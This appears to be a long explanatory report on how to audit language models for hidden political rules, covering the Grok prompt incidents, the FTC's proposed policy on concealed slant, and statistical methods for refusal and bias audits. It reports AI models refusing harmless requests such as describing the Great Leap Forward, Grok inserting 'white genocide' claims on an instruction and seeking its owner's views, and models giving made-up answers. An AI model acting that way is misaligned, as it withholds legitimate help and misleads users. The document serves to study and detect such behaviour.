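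The stock explanations a model gives for refusing can be plainly inadequate. DeepSeek's model sometimes declined to describe the Great Leap Forward, saying it was an assistant "designed to provide helpful and harmless responses". Describing a famine from more than sixty years ago harms nobody, so this does not explain the refusal. Visible reasoning deserves the same caution, since it is also text that the model has learned to write. Researchers have built tools that examine a model's internal calculations instead, and they test these tools on models with planted behaviours.

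### Grok and its maker

The Grok incidents of 2025 show how much a published instruction or a company statement can add to the evidence from a model's answers. In February, users found the instruction about Musk and Trump in the system prompt, so they didn't have to infer it from Grok's answers.

In May, outsiders could see only Grok's answers, which brought up "white genocide" under posts on unrelated subjects. An instruction was an obvious possible cause, but a fault in the software that fed Grok posts from X, Musk's social network, might have produced similar answers. xAI then announced on X that an unauthorised change to the prompt had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The company also promised to publish Grok's system prompts.

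That settled whether there had been an instruction, because a company has little reason to invent an embarrassing one. It has more reason to call the change unauthorised, and outsiders could not check that claim.

A third case, in July, involved the new Grok 4. When users asked for its opinion on the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, it sometimes searched for Elon Musk's posts before replying. This looked very much like a rule to follow the owner's views, but the programmer Simon Willison found no such instruction in the system prompt. xAI said the model had no opinion of its own but had information about who built it, so it searched for what the company or Musk had said.

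If xAI was right, Grok had a political habit that looked like company policy, though nobody had written such a policy. But xAI was itself under suspicion when it gave this explanation, and even if the system prompt contained no such policy, later training could still have introduced a slant.

### Disclosure and the FTC proposal

If outsiders can't identify a rule, one remedy is to make companies disclose it. In July 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the law against deceptive business practices, proposed to apply that law to concealed slant in AI. Its *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) interprets Section 5 of the FTC Act and was open for public comment until 31 July. In its announcement, the FTC (2026) argues that companies may be deceiving consumers if they distort output "to achieve undisclosed ideological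 objectives", because consumers expect objectivity and accuracy and the companies' own advertising encourages that expectation.

A company could avoid liability by disclosing its aims. According to Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* (2026), a law firm's summary, it would have to do so repeatedly, clearly and conspicuously. Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) adds that a notice buried in the terms of service may not be enough. Ordinary factual errors caused by the limits of the technology would not count as deception, though false claims about how often they occur might.

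The word "objectives" implies that someone intended the result. A matched pair of prompts could show the FTC that a model favours one party, but not that its developer intended this. Unlike auditors, the agency can demand internal documents. Steptoe's *FTC proposes policy statement addressing AI accuracy under state AI laws* (2026), from another law firm, advises companies to consider whether they properly document decisions about steering their models. Such records would be better evidence of a hidden policy than any number of prompts.

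Critics think the proposal would give the government too much power over what models say. Three digital rights groups, Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026), argue that a chatbot has no neutral version for a company to distort. After its first training, a model is barely usable, and every later step involves choices about how it should behave. The groups compare the proposal to a rule requiring newspapers either to change their editorial practices or to carry a government-approved warning about their ideology. In their view, that would violate the First Amendment, which protects free speech from the US government.

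They also object that the proposal singles out one side of politics. Its examples of distortion include correcting "historical injustices" and pursuing "equity", and the FTC wrote it on President Trump's orders. They warn that a later administration could use the same power against a model's answers on climate or vaccines. The National Consumer Law Center's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* makes the related complaint that the FTC treats efforts to remove discrimination from AI systems as ideological bias.

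The three groups prefer disclosure of plain facts and suggest, as one option, requiring companies to publish their system prompts. These prompts already exist, so publishing them wouldn't force a company to profess an ideology. Publishing them would have exposed Grok's February instruction immediately, but it would reveal nothing about the restriction in R1's weights or about a filter that blocks a question before it reaches the model.

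The America First Policy Institute, a conservative group, wants Congress to consider requiring specifications that describe how a system should behave. It also says that the government shouldn't dictate where companies "set the ideological dial". Specifications would make variation probes more useful, because an auditor could compare a model's answers with its maker's stated intentions. The specifications would still depend on the maker's honesty and its knowledge of what training had done to the model.

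A company can't disclose an influence it hasn't noticed. FDD's *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026), a comment from an American foreign policy institute, supports the FTC but says the agency overlooks foreign governments that shape the text that models learn from. It asks for labels on answers that rely heavily on hostile states' media. Labeling is practical when a chatbot cites a web page it has just opened, but much harder for training text, where official phrases mostly come from unofficial websites.

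### Unequal treatment without a known cause

Auditors can accept most of the argument that answers alone cannot identify a rule and still defend their results. A demonstrator who can't get a model to write a flyer against the Thai king is affected the same way whether the cause is a filter, a training example or an executive's decision. To show unequal treatment, an auditor needs only suitable matched pairs of prompts and a difference between the answers that is larger than random variation. The Oversight Board takes this position when it says that models reinforce restrictive speech laws "whether through intentional design choices or not".

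In *Chilling Political Dissent*, an article for the American Enterprise Institute, Calvert (2026) finds the Board's evidence more persuasive than the FTC's for a similar reason. The Board measured a difference and admitted it couldn't explain it. The FTC began with a suspicion about companies' motives, and all but one of its examples were hypothetical.

Auditors can also reply that the phrase "answers alone" is too broad. A user saw the vanishing text on a screen, and researchers tested R1's weights by sending prompts and reading the replies. Both methods ruled out some explanations because researchers changed the conditions or watched the reply as it formed, and neither required help from DeepSeek. The underdetermination argument is strongest against audits that collect finished answers through one route.

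Differences in a model's answers are useful even when the auditor cannot explain them, because they give regulators and journalists a reason to ask for documents. xAI admitted the change to Grok after people noticed its strange replies, and might never have mentioned it otherwise. The Board has asked AI companies to disclose how they respond to government requests that affect their models' output. Those records could show whether Thailand ever asked for the king to be protected, which an auditor cannot learn by prompting models for flyers.

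## How large a difference must be and how many prompts it takes

An auditor who wants to show unequal treatment must first measure the noise floor, then collect enough prompts to distinguish a real difference from it.

### The noise floor when countries change places

In *Poli-Bias*, Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues (2026) measured both the noise and the difference on questions about war. They wrote 61 scenarios in which one country breaks international law in attacking another, for example by dropping a 2,000-pound bomb on an apartment building to kill one suspected militant. Each scenario had two versions with the aggressor and target swapped, such as Russia bombing Ukrainian civilians and Ukraine bombing Russian civilians. The year, the invented town and the death toll stayed the same.

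Each prompt gave the model one of four tasks: classify the act under international law, rate its severity from 1 to 10, defend the aggressor, or argue for the target. Seven open models each answered 800 pairs of prompts, for a total of 5,600 pairs. For each model, 600 pairs involved countries in conflict or tension, such as Russia and Ukraine or China and Taiwan. The other 200 were controls that named either real countries with no recent conflict, such as France and Germany, or invented ones, such as Estrygon and Barataria.

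A judge model, Claude Opus 4.5, compared the two answers in each pair on five points: loaded wording, seriousness of the harm, depth of argument, legal standards and assignment of responsibility. It scored each point from 0 for no inconsistency to 3 for a clear one, such as opposite legal conclusions from identical facts. The total therefore runs from 0, for a perfectly even-handed model, to 15.

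To find the noise floor, the researchers took 100 prompts per model, kept the countries the same and reworded only the opening sentence, to "Please consider the following scenario". The judge then compared the answer to each reworded prompt with the answer to the original. Only 7 per cent of the 653 usable pairs scored 0.

| Change to the prompt | Conflict and tension | Controls |
|---|---|---|
| Opening sentence reworded | 2.54 | 2.25 |
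| Countries swapped | 3.78 | 2.82 |
| Added by the swap (95% interval) | 1.24 (0.89 to 1.62) | 0.57 (0.15 to 1.00) |

An auditor who reported all 3.78 points as political bias would have been badly wrong, because about two-thirds of that appeared when the only change was adding "please". Only the other 1.24 points are evidence of unequal treatment.

Some of the 1.24 points probably comes from changing names at all, since the control swaps, between two countries with no quarrel or two that don't exist, added 0.57 points. Abboud and colleagues therefore rely mainly on the gap between conflict pairs and controls, which they call a conservative estimate. On the items in the table that gap is 0.96 points, but 0.29 of it was already there when only the opening sentence changed, which leaves 0.67 to attribute to the countries' politics. The 0.29 could be due to chance, since the intervals for the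 two baselines overlap.

The noise floor also depends on the change used to measure it. Adding "please" is one of the mildest possible rewordings, and a fuller paraphrase would probably have produced a higher floor.

### Seven models against their own controls

On the full set of prompts, every model was less consistent about countries in conflict or tension than about the controls.

| Model | Developed in | Controls | Conflict and tension | Gap (95% interval) |
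|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | US | 2.45 | 2.95 | 0.50 (0.30 to 0.69) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | US | 2.23 | 2.87 | 0.64 (0.22 to 1.07) |
| GPT-OSS-20B | US | 3.75 | 4.53 | 0.78 (0.45 to 1.12) |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | EU | 2.90 | 3.78 | 0.88 (0.67 to 1.07) |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | China | 3.63 | 4.95 | 1.32 (0.88 to 1.74) |
| Qwen3.5-397B | China | 2.43 | 4.16 | 1.73 (1.33 to 2.14) |
| Qwen3.5-122B | China | 2.85 | 4.96 | 2.11 (1.53 to 2.68) |

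The gap between conflict pairs and controls was more than twice as large for Qwen3.5-397B as for GPT-OSS-20B. Qwen3.5-397B was fairly steady on the controls, while GPT-OSS-20B was inconsistent about everything, including invented countries. Without controls, GPT-OSS-20B would look more biased, because it scored 4.53 on conflict pairs and Qwen3.5-397B scored 4.16.

Much of the Qwen models' gap came from answers that disputed the scenario. In 22.3 per cent of conflict pairs, Qwen3.5-122B rejected the premise for one country but not the other, for example by saying that the events had not happened. Its score on conflict pairs fell from 4.96 to 3.27 when the researchers left out these pairs. Telling the model to assume the stated facts were accurate lowered its score by 1.08 points. A model that finds one version of a war more believable will treat the two countries differently even if it favours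 neither.

Another result looks more like a rule about a particular country. Qwen3.5-122B scored 1.63 points higher on scenarios involving China than on its other conflict pairs, and Qwen3.5-397B scored 2.43 points higher. No other model scored more than 0.55 points higher.

Across the study's seven models, excluding pairs with no clear direction, the answers favoured Ukraine over Russia 86 per cent of the time and the United States over China 76 per cent of the time. They also favoured Aurelia over Ferrum, two invented countries, 76 per cent of the time. The researchers suggest that the sound of the names may have played a part. A lean of that size towards a real country is therefore weak evidence of a political preference unless other checks also show it.

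### Topic, wording and repeated sampling

A single noise figure doesn't tell an auditor how to reduce the noise. For that, it helps to split the variation by source. Suppose an auditor asks about many topics $s$, words each one in several ways $v$, and repeats each wording $r$ times. Averaging the repeats gives a mean for each wording, $\bar{y}_{s,v}$, and averaging those gives a mean for each topic, $\bar{y}_s$. The total variance is then the sum of three parts:

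$$\text{Var}(y) = \underbrace{\text{Var}_s(\bar{y}_s)}_{\text{topic}} + \underbrace{E_s[\text{Var}_v(\bar{y}_{s,v})]}_{\text{wording}} + \underbrace{E_{s,v}[\text{Var}_r(y_{s,v,r})]}_{\text{repeated sampling}}$$

Huang, Padó and Weeber (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance*, estimated these parts for four small open models. They took 239 policy statements from online quizzes that match voters with parties, rewrote them in set ways, and asked each model 30 times per wording to rate its agreement from 1 to 7. One rewrite changed only the emphasis. For example, a statement about what event organisers may request then began "It is the vaccination certificate that". Their variances for this rewrite give the following shares.

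| Model | Topic | Wording | Repeated sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 73% | 24% | 3% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 74% | 24% | 2% |
| Qwen3 4B | 61% | 29% | 10% |
| Qwen3 14B | 68% | 25% | 7% |

Topic should account for most of the variation, since a model that gave the same rating to every policy would have no views to measure. Wording accounted for far more of the rest than random variation between repeated answers did, so an auditor who repeats one wording a thousand times removes only the smallest of the three parts. Two wordings of the same statement typically differed by 0.6 to 1.2 points on the seven-point scale. A gentler rewrite, which changed "request" to "make a request for", reduced wording's share of the variation to between 7 and 13 per cent.

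In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) applied a similar split to the Political Compass Test. They gave the test to eight Gemma and Qwen models in 300 configurations that varied the language, instructions, answer labels, order of options and other features. Each setting appeared about equally often, so they could estimate how far each one moved the result. Changing the language often shifted a model's score by 0.5 to 0.8 points on a scale from −10 to +10.

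Fixed answering habits can produce much larger shifts. With the options in their standard order, a model that always picked the first one would score 4.36 points towards the authoritarian end, whatever the statements were about. The researchers therefore reversed the order of the options and of their labels and averaged the results, which puts such a model at the centre. The smallest Gemma model ended up near the centre, but its individual answers leaned left or right no more consistently than random guesses would, so an auditor who saw only its final position might have mistaken it for a moderate.

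Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering the temperature to remove randomness from a model's answers. If the probability of "yes" to a yes-or-no question varies evenly from 0 to 1 across a set of prompts, the variance between prompts is 1/12. Temperature 0 rounds each probability to 0 or 1, which raises that variance to 1/4. Repeating a prompt averages away only the randomness within it, so lowering the temperature turns noise the auditor could have removed with repeats into noise that only more prompts will reduce. Debevc and colleagues found much the same in their four largest models, where total variation stayed roughly flat as the temperature fell but more of it came from the prompt.

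### Paired differences and clustered errors

Miller wrote his formulas for comparing two AI models on the same questions, but they work equally well for comparing two countries in the same request. The simplest improvement is to analyse the difference within each matched pair, rather than comparing two overall averages. If $A$ and $B$ are the scores for the two countries, the variance of the difference is

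$$\text{Var}(A - B) = \text{Var}(A) + \text{Var}(B) - 2\,\text{Cov}(A, B)$$

Models are more likely to refuse some requests than others, whichever country the requests name. The covariance between the paired results is then positive, and subtracting it makes the comparison more precise without requiring more prompts. In an example from *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025), an unpaired comparison of two models on 164 programming problems needs a gap of about 11 percentage points to reach significance. Pairing the results and averaging several answers to each problem lowers that to between 2 and 4 points.

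Clustering works in the other direction. Answers to the same prompt, or to several prompts built from one template, tend to resemble each other, so each new one adds less information than an independent answer would. The usual standard error ignores this. Miller's correction first adds up, within each cluster $c$, how far each answer lies above or below the overall average. If that total is $D_c$ and there are $n$ answers in all, the corrected error is

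$$SE_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_c D_c^2}$$

If answers in a cluster tend to fall on the same side of the average, their deviations add up instead of cancelling out, and the error grows. Correcting for this tripled the estimated error on a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages.

The correction can change a study's findings. *RAW* (2026) used logs of real chatbot conversations to estimate the effects of refusals. Of its 13 estimates, 10 were statistically significant when the analysis treated all conversations as independent, but only 7 were after it grouped them by user or by prompt. The only significant positive estimate lost its significance when its standard error grew more than sixfold.

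A study can therefore be small even if it runs many trials. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) ran 840 trials on each model, but they came from only 20 underlying items, so it clustered its errors by item. Abboud and colleagues similarly calculated their intervals by resampling whole scenarios rather than single pairs of answers.

### Sample size for two refusal rates

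Before running an audit, the auditor has to choose how often to accept being wrong. The usual choices are a 5 per cent significance level, meaning a 5 per cent chance of announcing a difference that doesn't exist, and 80 per cent statistical power, meaning an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of a given size if it does exist. Miller gives the number of independent questions needed as

$$n = \left(\frac{z_1 + z_2}{\delta}\right)^2 \left(V + \frac{R_A + R_B}{K}\right)$$

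Here $\delta$ is the smallest difference the auditor wants to detect. The two $z$ values come from the normal distribution and are 1.96 and 0.84 for the usual choices of significance level and power. $V$ is the variance of the true difference across questions, and $K$ is the number of times the auditor asks each question. $R_A$ and $R_B$ are the variances of repeated answers to one question in each group. If the auditor asks each question once and the two groups of answers are uncorrelated, the second bracket becomes $p_A(1-p_A) + p_B(1-p_B)$, where $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the refusal rates.

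The Oversight Board's refusal rates for critical material, 34 per cent for restrictive jurisdictions and 14 per cent for permissive ones, make a convenient example:

$$n = \frac{7.85 \times (0.34 \times 0.66 + 0.14 \times 0.86)}{0.20^2} \approx 68$$

So 68 independent prompts in each group are enough. GPT-5.2's rates in the same study were 24 and 23 per cent. Detecting that one-point difference would take about 28,200 prompts in each group, because the formula squares the difference, so a difference 20 times smaller needs about 400 times as many prompts. The study could therefore show that GPT-5.2 had no large gap, but could not rule out a gap of one point.

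Matched pairs reduce both numbers. If the two answers in a pair have a correlation of 0.5, 36 pairs are enough for the larger difference and about 14,100 for the smaller one.

These are numbers of independent prompts, and many audits repeat each prompt instead. When each prompt has $m$ answers and the correlation between answers to the same prompt is $\rho$, the variance grows by a factor called the design effect:

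$$1 + (m - 1)\rho$$

In the Oversight Board's design, each model received 200 requests for critical material about each group of jurisdictions, made up of 40 different prompts sent five times each. If the correlation between repeats of the same prompt was 0.8, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.8 = 4.2, so the 200 responses count as about 48 independent ones. The study would then have had 80 per cent power to detect a rise from 14 per cent to about 38 per cent in a single model, but less power to detect a rise to 34 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4's gap of 43 points was well above the roughly 24 points needed.

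The 0.8 is an assumption, and the true figure can be very different. *RefusalBench* (2026), a test of refusals on biological research prompts, found that differences between prompts explained only 2.2 per cent of the variation in outcomes. At that correlation, 200 responses would count as about 184 independent ones. But the figure pools several AI models, and repeated answers from one model may be more alike. In Larsen's tests of harmful requests, at least 72 per cent of the requests drew the same kind of reply from a given model all 20 times. An auditor should measure the correlation in a small pilot and use it to plan the full study.

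*LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) shows how to use a pilot. Its researchers first ran each of their tests on five models with 20 items per test. They estimated the variance between models, $s_b^2$, and within a model, $s_w^2$, then chose the number of items $n$ that would make

$$\frac{s_b^2}{s_b^2 + s_w^2/n} = 0.90$$

Real differences between the models would account for 90 per cent of the variation in their average scores. Five models give only a rough estimate of $s_b^2$, so the researchers increased $n$ by half where resources allowed.

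A few repeats of a single prompt can detect only extreme differences. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a protocol for auditing which brands chatbots recommend, simulated five runs of one prompt under each of two conditions. One standard test detected a large true effect only 15 to 19 per cent of the time. In the results for protest flyers, five refusals out of five for one leader and none out of five for another give an exact two-sided p-value of 0.008. Four refusals against none give 0.048. Gemini 3 Pro's three refusals for Xi and none for Trump give 0.17, which is not enough on its own to support a conclusion.

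Debevc and colleagues had 5,400 configurations per model and warn that in a study this large, almost any real effect becomes statistically significant, however small. An auditor should therefore decide in advance how large a difference would matter to a user, and report the size of the difference found as well as its p-value.

### Ten countries are only ten observations

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether models refuse more often for countries with restrictive speech laws. The laws vary by country, so a study of five restrictive and five permissive countries has ten observations for this question, even if it collects a million responses.

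In an exact rank test, the auditor orders the ten countries by refusal rate. If the laws made no difference, the five countries with restrictive laws would be equally likely to occupy any of the 252 possible sets of five places. One of those sets is the top five places and another is the bottom five, so a perfect separation gives a two-sided p-value of 2/252, or about 0.008.

If exactly one of the 25 possible pairs is out of order, with one permissive country just above one restrictive country, the p-value is 4/252, or about 0.016. This is because two of the 252 arrangements in each direction are at least that close to perfect, namely the perfect one and the one with a single pair out of order. With two pairs out of order the p-value is 0.032, and with three it is 0.056, which misses the 5 per cent threshold. More responses from each country would make the ordering more reliable, but would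 not lower the p-value for a given number of out-of-order pairs.

The Oversight Board's result may have looked like this, since Taiwan had the fifth-highest refusal rate. If four restrictive jurisdictions ranked above Taiwan and the fifth came directly after it, one pair was out of order. The p-value would then be 0.016, which is fairly strong evidence from ten countries. That evidence would still apply most directly to those ten, because the Board chose its restrictive jurisdictions partly for their prominence in debates about content moderation, and models may treat less famous censors differently.

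With three countries in each group, even a perfect separation gives a p-value of only 2/20, or 0.10, so this test could never reach significance. The same limit applies to comparisons between Chinese and Western models. In *Poli-Bias*, all three Chinese models had larger gaps than all four others. This is a perfect separation, but there are only 35 ways to choose three models out of seven, so the p-value is 2/35, or 0.057. Two of the three Chinese models also come from the same developer, which weakens the evidence further. The 5,600 prompt pairs show convincingly that these three models had large gaps, but they can't show that Chinese models in general do.

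### Rare triggers

A hidden rule may apply to very few prompts, for instance only those that mention one minor scandal. If a behaviour appears in a share $p$ of the prompts an auditor might send, the chance of seeing it at least once in $n$ independent prompts is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

An auditor needs 299 prompts for a 95 per cent chance of seeing a behaviour at least once if it occurs on 1 per cent of prompts. Sixty prompts give only a 45 per cent chance. A behaviour that occurs once in a thousand prompts needs about 3,000 for the same 95 per cent chance. If the behaviour doesn't appear in 300 prompts, the auditor can be 95 per cent confident that it affects less than about 1 per cent of such prompts, but not that it doesn't exist.

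These numbers apply only to a varied sample of prompts. If a filter responds to one name, a prompt without that name will never trigger it, and sending that prompt 300 times reveals no more about the filter than sending it once.

Showing a difference takes far more prompts than seeing the behaviour once. If a model refuses 1 per cent of requests about one country by chance and 2 per cent about another because of a rule, the auditor needs about 2,300 independent prompts for each country to distinguish the two rates.

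### Many comparisons

Audits usually compare many models and countries, and each comparison is another chance to mistake luck for a real difference. With ten independent tests at the 5 per cent level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40 per cent. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, shows that the chance can be lower when the tests share data. Comparing four models in pairs takes six tests, which would give a 26 per cent chance of a false alarm if they were independent. In simulations with four equally good models that answered the same questions, the rate was 19 per cent, still almost four times the intended 5 per cent.

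The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of tests. With ten tests, each would have to pass at 0.5 per cent. Distinguishing 34 from 14 per cent would then take 115 independent prompts per group instead of 68. Holm's method gives the same protection with less loss of power. It divides the significance level by the full number of tests only for the smallest p-value, by one less for the next smallest, and so on until a test fails. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is more lenient because it limits the expected share of findings that are false, rather than the chance of having any false findings.

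Corrections like these often eliminate apparently significant results. Mandujano Reyes compared six real models on 1,497 exam questions. Five of the 15 differences were significant before correction and three afterwards. Chandrahas (2026) used *evalci*, a software library that runs these tests, to reanalyse a published ranking of nine models on about 14,000 questions. After Holm's correction for all 36 possible comparisons, three of the eight differences between adjacent models in the ranking were no longer significant.

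The correction for multiple comparisons has to cover every comparison the auditor ran, including those left out of the report. An auditor who tests a hundred politicians and publishes only the five most lopsided results may be publishing results that are due only to chance. One way to avoid this is to use the first run only to pick suspicious cases, then test those again with new prompts.

### Errors in scoring

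Even with enough prompts, scoring errors can distort a difference. The Oversight Board's classifiers missed about 2 per cent of refusals and wrongly flagged about 3 per cent of other replies. Errors at those rates would shrink a true gap of 20 points by only one point.

When a behaviour is rare, most of the flagged replies can be mistakes. If a model refuses 1 per cent of 300 requests, the same classifiers would flag about 11 replies, roughly 8 of them wrongly. Someone therefore has to read every flagged reply before the auditor reports anything.

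Scores for slant are less reliable than counts of refusals. In *Poli-Bias*, the judge scored each pair of answers twice, in opposite orders, and gave the same total both times for only 44 per cent of pairs. The two totals differed by 0.83 points on average, which is more than swapping the countries added to the score on the control prompts. Abboud and colleagues used the mean of the two totals. Averaging over hundreds of pairs makes a model's overall score fairly stable, but the score for any single pair is unreliable.

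Judges can also use the same scale differently. A second judge, GLM-4.7, scored every model 1.5 to 2.2 points higher than Claude did on the conflict pairs, but it still found a gap between conflict pairs and controls in all seven models. A judge that scores everything harshly leaves such gaps roughly intact, so auditors should compare scores only from the same judge.

A judge that scores unevenly is more dangerous than one that scores everything harshly, because it can create a difference that isn't in the answers. To test for this, the researchers hid the country names and rescored a sample. The scores Claude gave as judge fell by 0.25 points for conflict pairs and 0.05 for invented countries. The extra 0.20 is small beside Qwen3.5-122B's gap of 2.11 but would be a large part of Gemma's 0.50. Hiding the names had more effect on which country came out ahead. Israel did better in 78 per cent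 of its pairs when Claude could see the names and in 50 per cent when it could not. Hiding the names may have removed a bias about Israel or prevented the judge from using relevant knowledge, and the researchers could not tell which.

Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026), in *Same Text, Different Numbers*, found that some qualities are much harder to score than others. Seven models from different companies rated 1,946 transcripts of corporate earnings calls on 13 measures. The correlation between two models' rankings averaged 0.52, but it was 0.85 for positive or negative tone and 0.32 for integrity. About a third of the variation in scores reflected differences between transcripts that the models agreed on. Another third came from some models consistently scoring higher than others, and the rest came from individual models scoring particular transcripts unusually high or low. Precise instructions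 did not solve the problem. The correlation was lowest, at 0.23, when the researchers asked the models to count specific details such as names and dates.

An auditor can expect judges to agree more on whether an answer is favourable than on subtler qualities such as fairness. Averaging several judges' scores improves the ranking of answers more than the scores themselves, which still depend on which judges the auditor picked.

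### Repeats show stability and new prompts show generality

An auditor with a fixed budget has to choose between repeating prompts and trying new ones. Repeats show how stable an answer is. If a model refuses a prompt five times out of five, the auditor can be 95 per cent confident only that it refuses that prompt more than 55 per cent of the time. With a hundred refusals out of a hundred, the auditor can be equally confident that the refusal rate is above 97 per cent.

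Repeating a prompt doesn't show how the model would respond to other prompts. Wang's example is a model that always gives the same answer to a given question. Rerunning the test would show no variation, but a different set of equally good questions could produce a different score. This doesn't matter if the auditor cares only about one particular sentence. But when the claim is about how a model treats a country, the requests in the audit are a sample of all the requests people might make about that country, and a larger sample needs new requests.

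Miller's formulas show that repeating questions has quickly diminishing returns. In one of his examples, a second answer to each question cuts the variance of the average score by a third and four answers cut it by half, but no number of repeats can cut it by more than two-thirds. Distinguishing 34 from 14 per cent takes 68 prompts per group if the auditor asks each one once. Asking each one five times, with a correlation of 0.8 between answers to the same prompt, lowers that to 57 prompts but raises the number of responses from 68 to 285.

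Most requests should therefore use new prompts, with enough repeats of some prompts to estimate the noise. The new prompts also need to differ in more than the name they contain. The Oversight Board planned 4,000 requests for critical material, but all of them asked for either a flyer or a limerick. Requests for speeches, cartoons or newspaper columns would have shown more about how the models handle political criticism than thousands of extra requests for limericks.

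## What the language of the question can show

Suppose a Chinese chatbot refuses to describe a protest when a user asks about it in Chinese. Censors may have removed accounts of the protest from the model's Chinese training text. In that case the model should do better in English, because English accounts survive. If the developer trained the model to avoid the subject, it may refuse in both languages. An auditor can therefore ask the same question in both languages and measure the difference between the answers, called the language gap.

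Neither prediction is certain. A developer that writes its safety examples in Chinese may produce a rule that works best in Chinese. Slanted text can also affect answers in other languages, as Waight and colleagues found when they retrained Llama on Chinese news. The language gap is more informative when the auditor compares it across developers and subjects.

### Nine models and 145 questions

Pan and Xu compared four Chinese models with five American ones. They took their 145 subjects from three sources: events that censors had removed from Chinese social media, Human Rights Watch reports on China, and Chinese Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked individually. Every question began "Please tell me about", and they asked each model every question in 100 separate conversations. Baidu's Ernie Bot answered only in Chinese, while the other eight models answered in both Chinese and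 English. The table shows the Chinese-language results.

| Model | Refused | Completely inaccurate |
|---|---|---|
| BaiChuan | 60% | 8% |
| DeepSeek | 36% | 22% |
| Ernie Bot | 32% | 18% |
| ChatGLM | 10% | 9% |
| Llama 2, "uncensored" version | 2.8% | not measured |
| GPT-4 | about 2% | 10–11% |
| Llama 2 | 1.3% | not measured |
| GPT-4o | 0–0.1% | 8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0% | 6–7% |

Every Chinese model refused more often than every American one. Temperature made almost no difference. DeepSeek refused 36.5 per cent of the time at both 0 and 0.7.

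The accuracy results are less clear. Pan and Xu called an answer completely inaccurate if it left out the key facts, for example that Gao Yu is a journalist whom the authorities arrested. They describe the Chinese models as significantly less accurate, but their regression supports this only for DeepSeek and Ernie Bot. BaiChuan and ChatGLM did about as well as GPT-4, although BaiChuan refused so often that it had fewer chances to be wrong.

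Some of the inaccurate answers disputed the question, others avoided it, and a few were made up. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo as a Japanese scientist known for nuclear weapons technology, although the question had called him a Nobel Peace Prize winner. A rule could produce that answer, but so could ignorance, since models often invent details about people they know little about. An inaccurate answer is therefore weaker evidence of a rule than a refusal is.

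Reply length is even weaker evidence. With refusals excluded, the Chinese models still wrote shorter replies on average, but most of that gap came from GPT-4o, which wrote nearly 1,000 characters per reply. Without GPT-4o, the American models averaged about 390 characters and the Chinese models about 360.

Pan and Xu also compared release dates. ChatGLM was the only Chinese model in a version from before August 2023, when China's rules on generative AI took effect, and it refused far less often than the three later ones. The American models changed little over the same period. This pattern would fit the rules having caused the refusals, but the comparison includes only one earlier Chinese model. Pan and Xu mention that ChatGLM's academic origins could also explain its low refusal rate. They believe that Chinese companies deliberately restrict answers to comply with the rules, but they present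 this as a conjecture that survived their checks, since they could not vary the regulation to test its effect.

### A difference in differences

Their argument has the form of a difference in differences, a method economists use to remove whatever two groups have in common. The refusal rates in this table are invented but roughly follow the pattern Pan and Xu describe.

| | Sensitive, in Chinese | Less sensitive, in Chinese | Sensitive, in English | Less sensitive, in English |
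|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese models | 35% | 8% | 28% | 6% |
| Other models | 2% | 1% | 1% | 0% |

In Chinese, the Chinese models refuse sensitive questions 27 points more often than less sensitive ones. For the other models the increase is 1 point. The difference in differences is

$$(35 - 8) - (2 - 1) = 26$$

The first subtraction removes each group's general tendency to refuse. The second removes whatever makes sensitive subjects harder for all models. In English the same calculation gives (28 − 6) − (1 − 0) = 21, so 21 of the 26 points remain. If gaps in Chinese text were the whole cause, most of the 26 should have disappeared. The other 5 points, a triple difference over origin, subject and language, could come from those gaps or from a rule that works better in Chinese.

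Several of the assumptions behind this calculation are doubtful. One is that the rule doesn't affect the less sensitive questions, but the 30 that Pan and Xu chose include Xi Jinping, Mao Zedong and Hong Kong's National Security Law. DeepSeek's filter reliably stopped a question about who leads China. If a rule also raises refusals on the less sensitive questions, the calculation underestimates its effect.

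The control topics should also be as well covered in the training text as the sensitive ones. Pan and Xu's check with a censored search engine works against this, because it favoured topics on which Chinese text is likely to be plentiful. A model that had only learned from censored text would therefore also do better on those topics. It might say "I don't know" about the others, which Pan and Xu counted as a refusal.

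The English results are the main answer to this objection, because English text covers most of the missing events, but this assumes that Chinese developers did not filter the English text. If they removed English accounts of forbidden events from their training data, the model would lack the information in both languages because of a rule the developer applied when choosing the text. DeepSeek also declined to give travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, which is hard to explain by missing text in any language. Pan and Xu suspect that nearby rock inscriptions praising Mao had triggered a restriction.

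The method also assumes that, without a rule, both groups of models would react to sensitive subjects in the same way. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) had trouble with this assumption in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*. They gave four Chinese and four American models 58 requests for help with authoritarian politics, such as manipulating an election, and 58 non-political harmful requests of similar severity, all in English. The gap between Chinese and American refusal rates was 18.4 points larger for the political requests. But when the researchers reassigned the labels "Chinese" and "American" in all 70 possible ways, 17 of the assignments gave a result at least as large (p = 0.243). Leaving out GPT-4o and Gemini lowered the estimate to −0.9 points.

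That result doesn't refute Pan and Xu, who asked for information rather than help in doing harm, but it shows how much such a comparison can depend on which American models the auditor includes. Liu and colleagues got clearer results by giving the same model requests about different countries. Chinese models refused the same political request substantially more often when it concerned Beijing or Shanghai than when it concerned Washington or an invented city.

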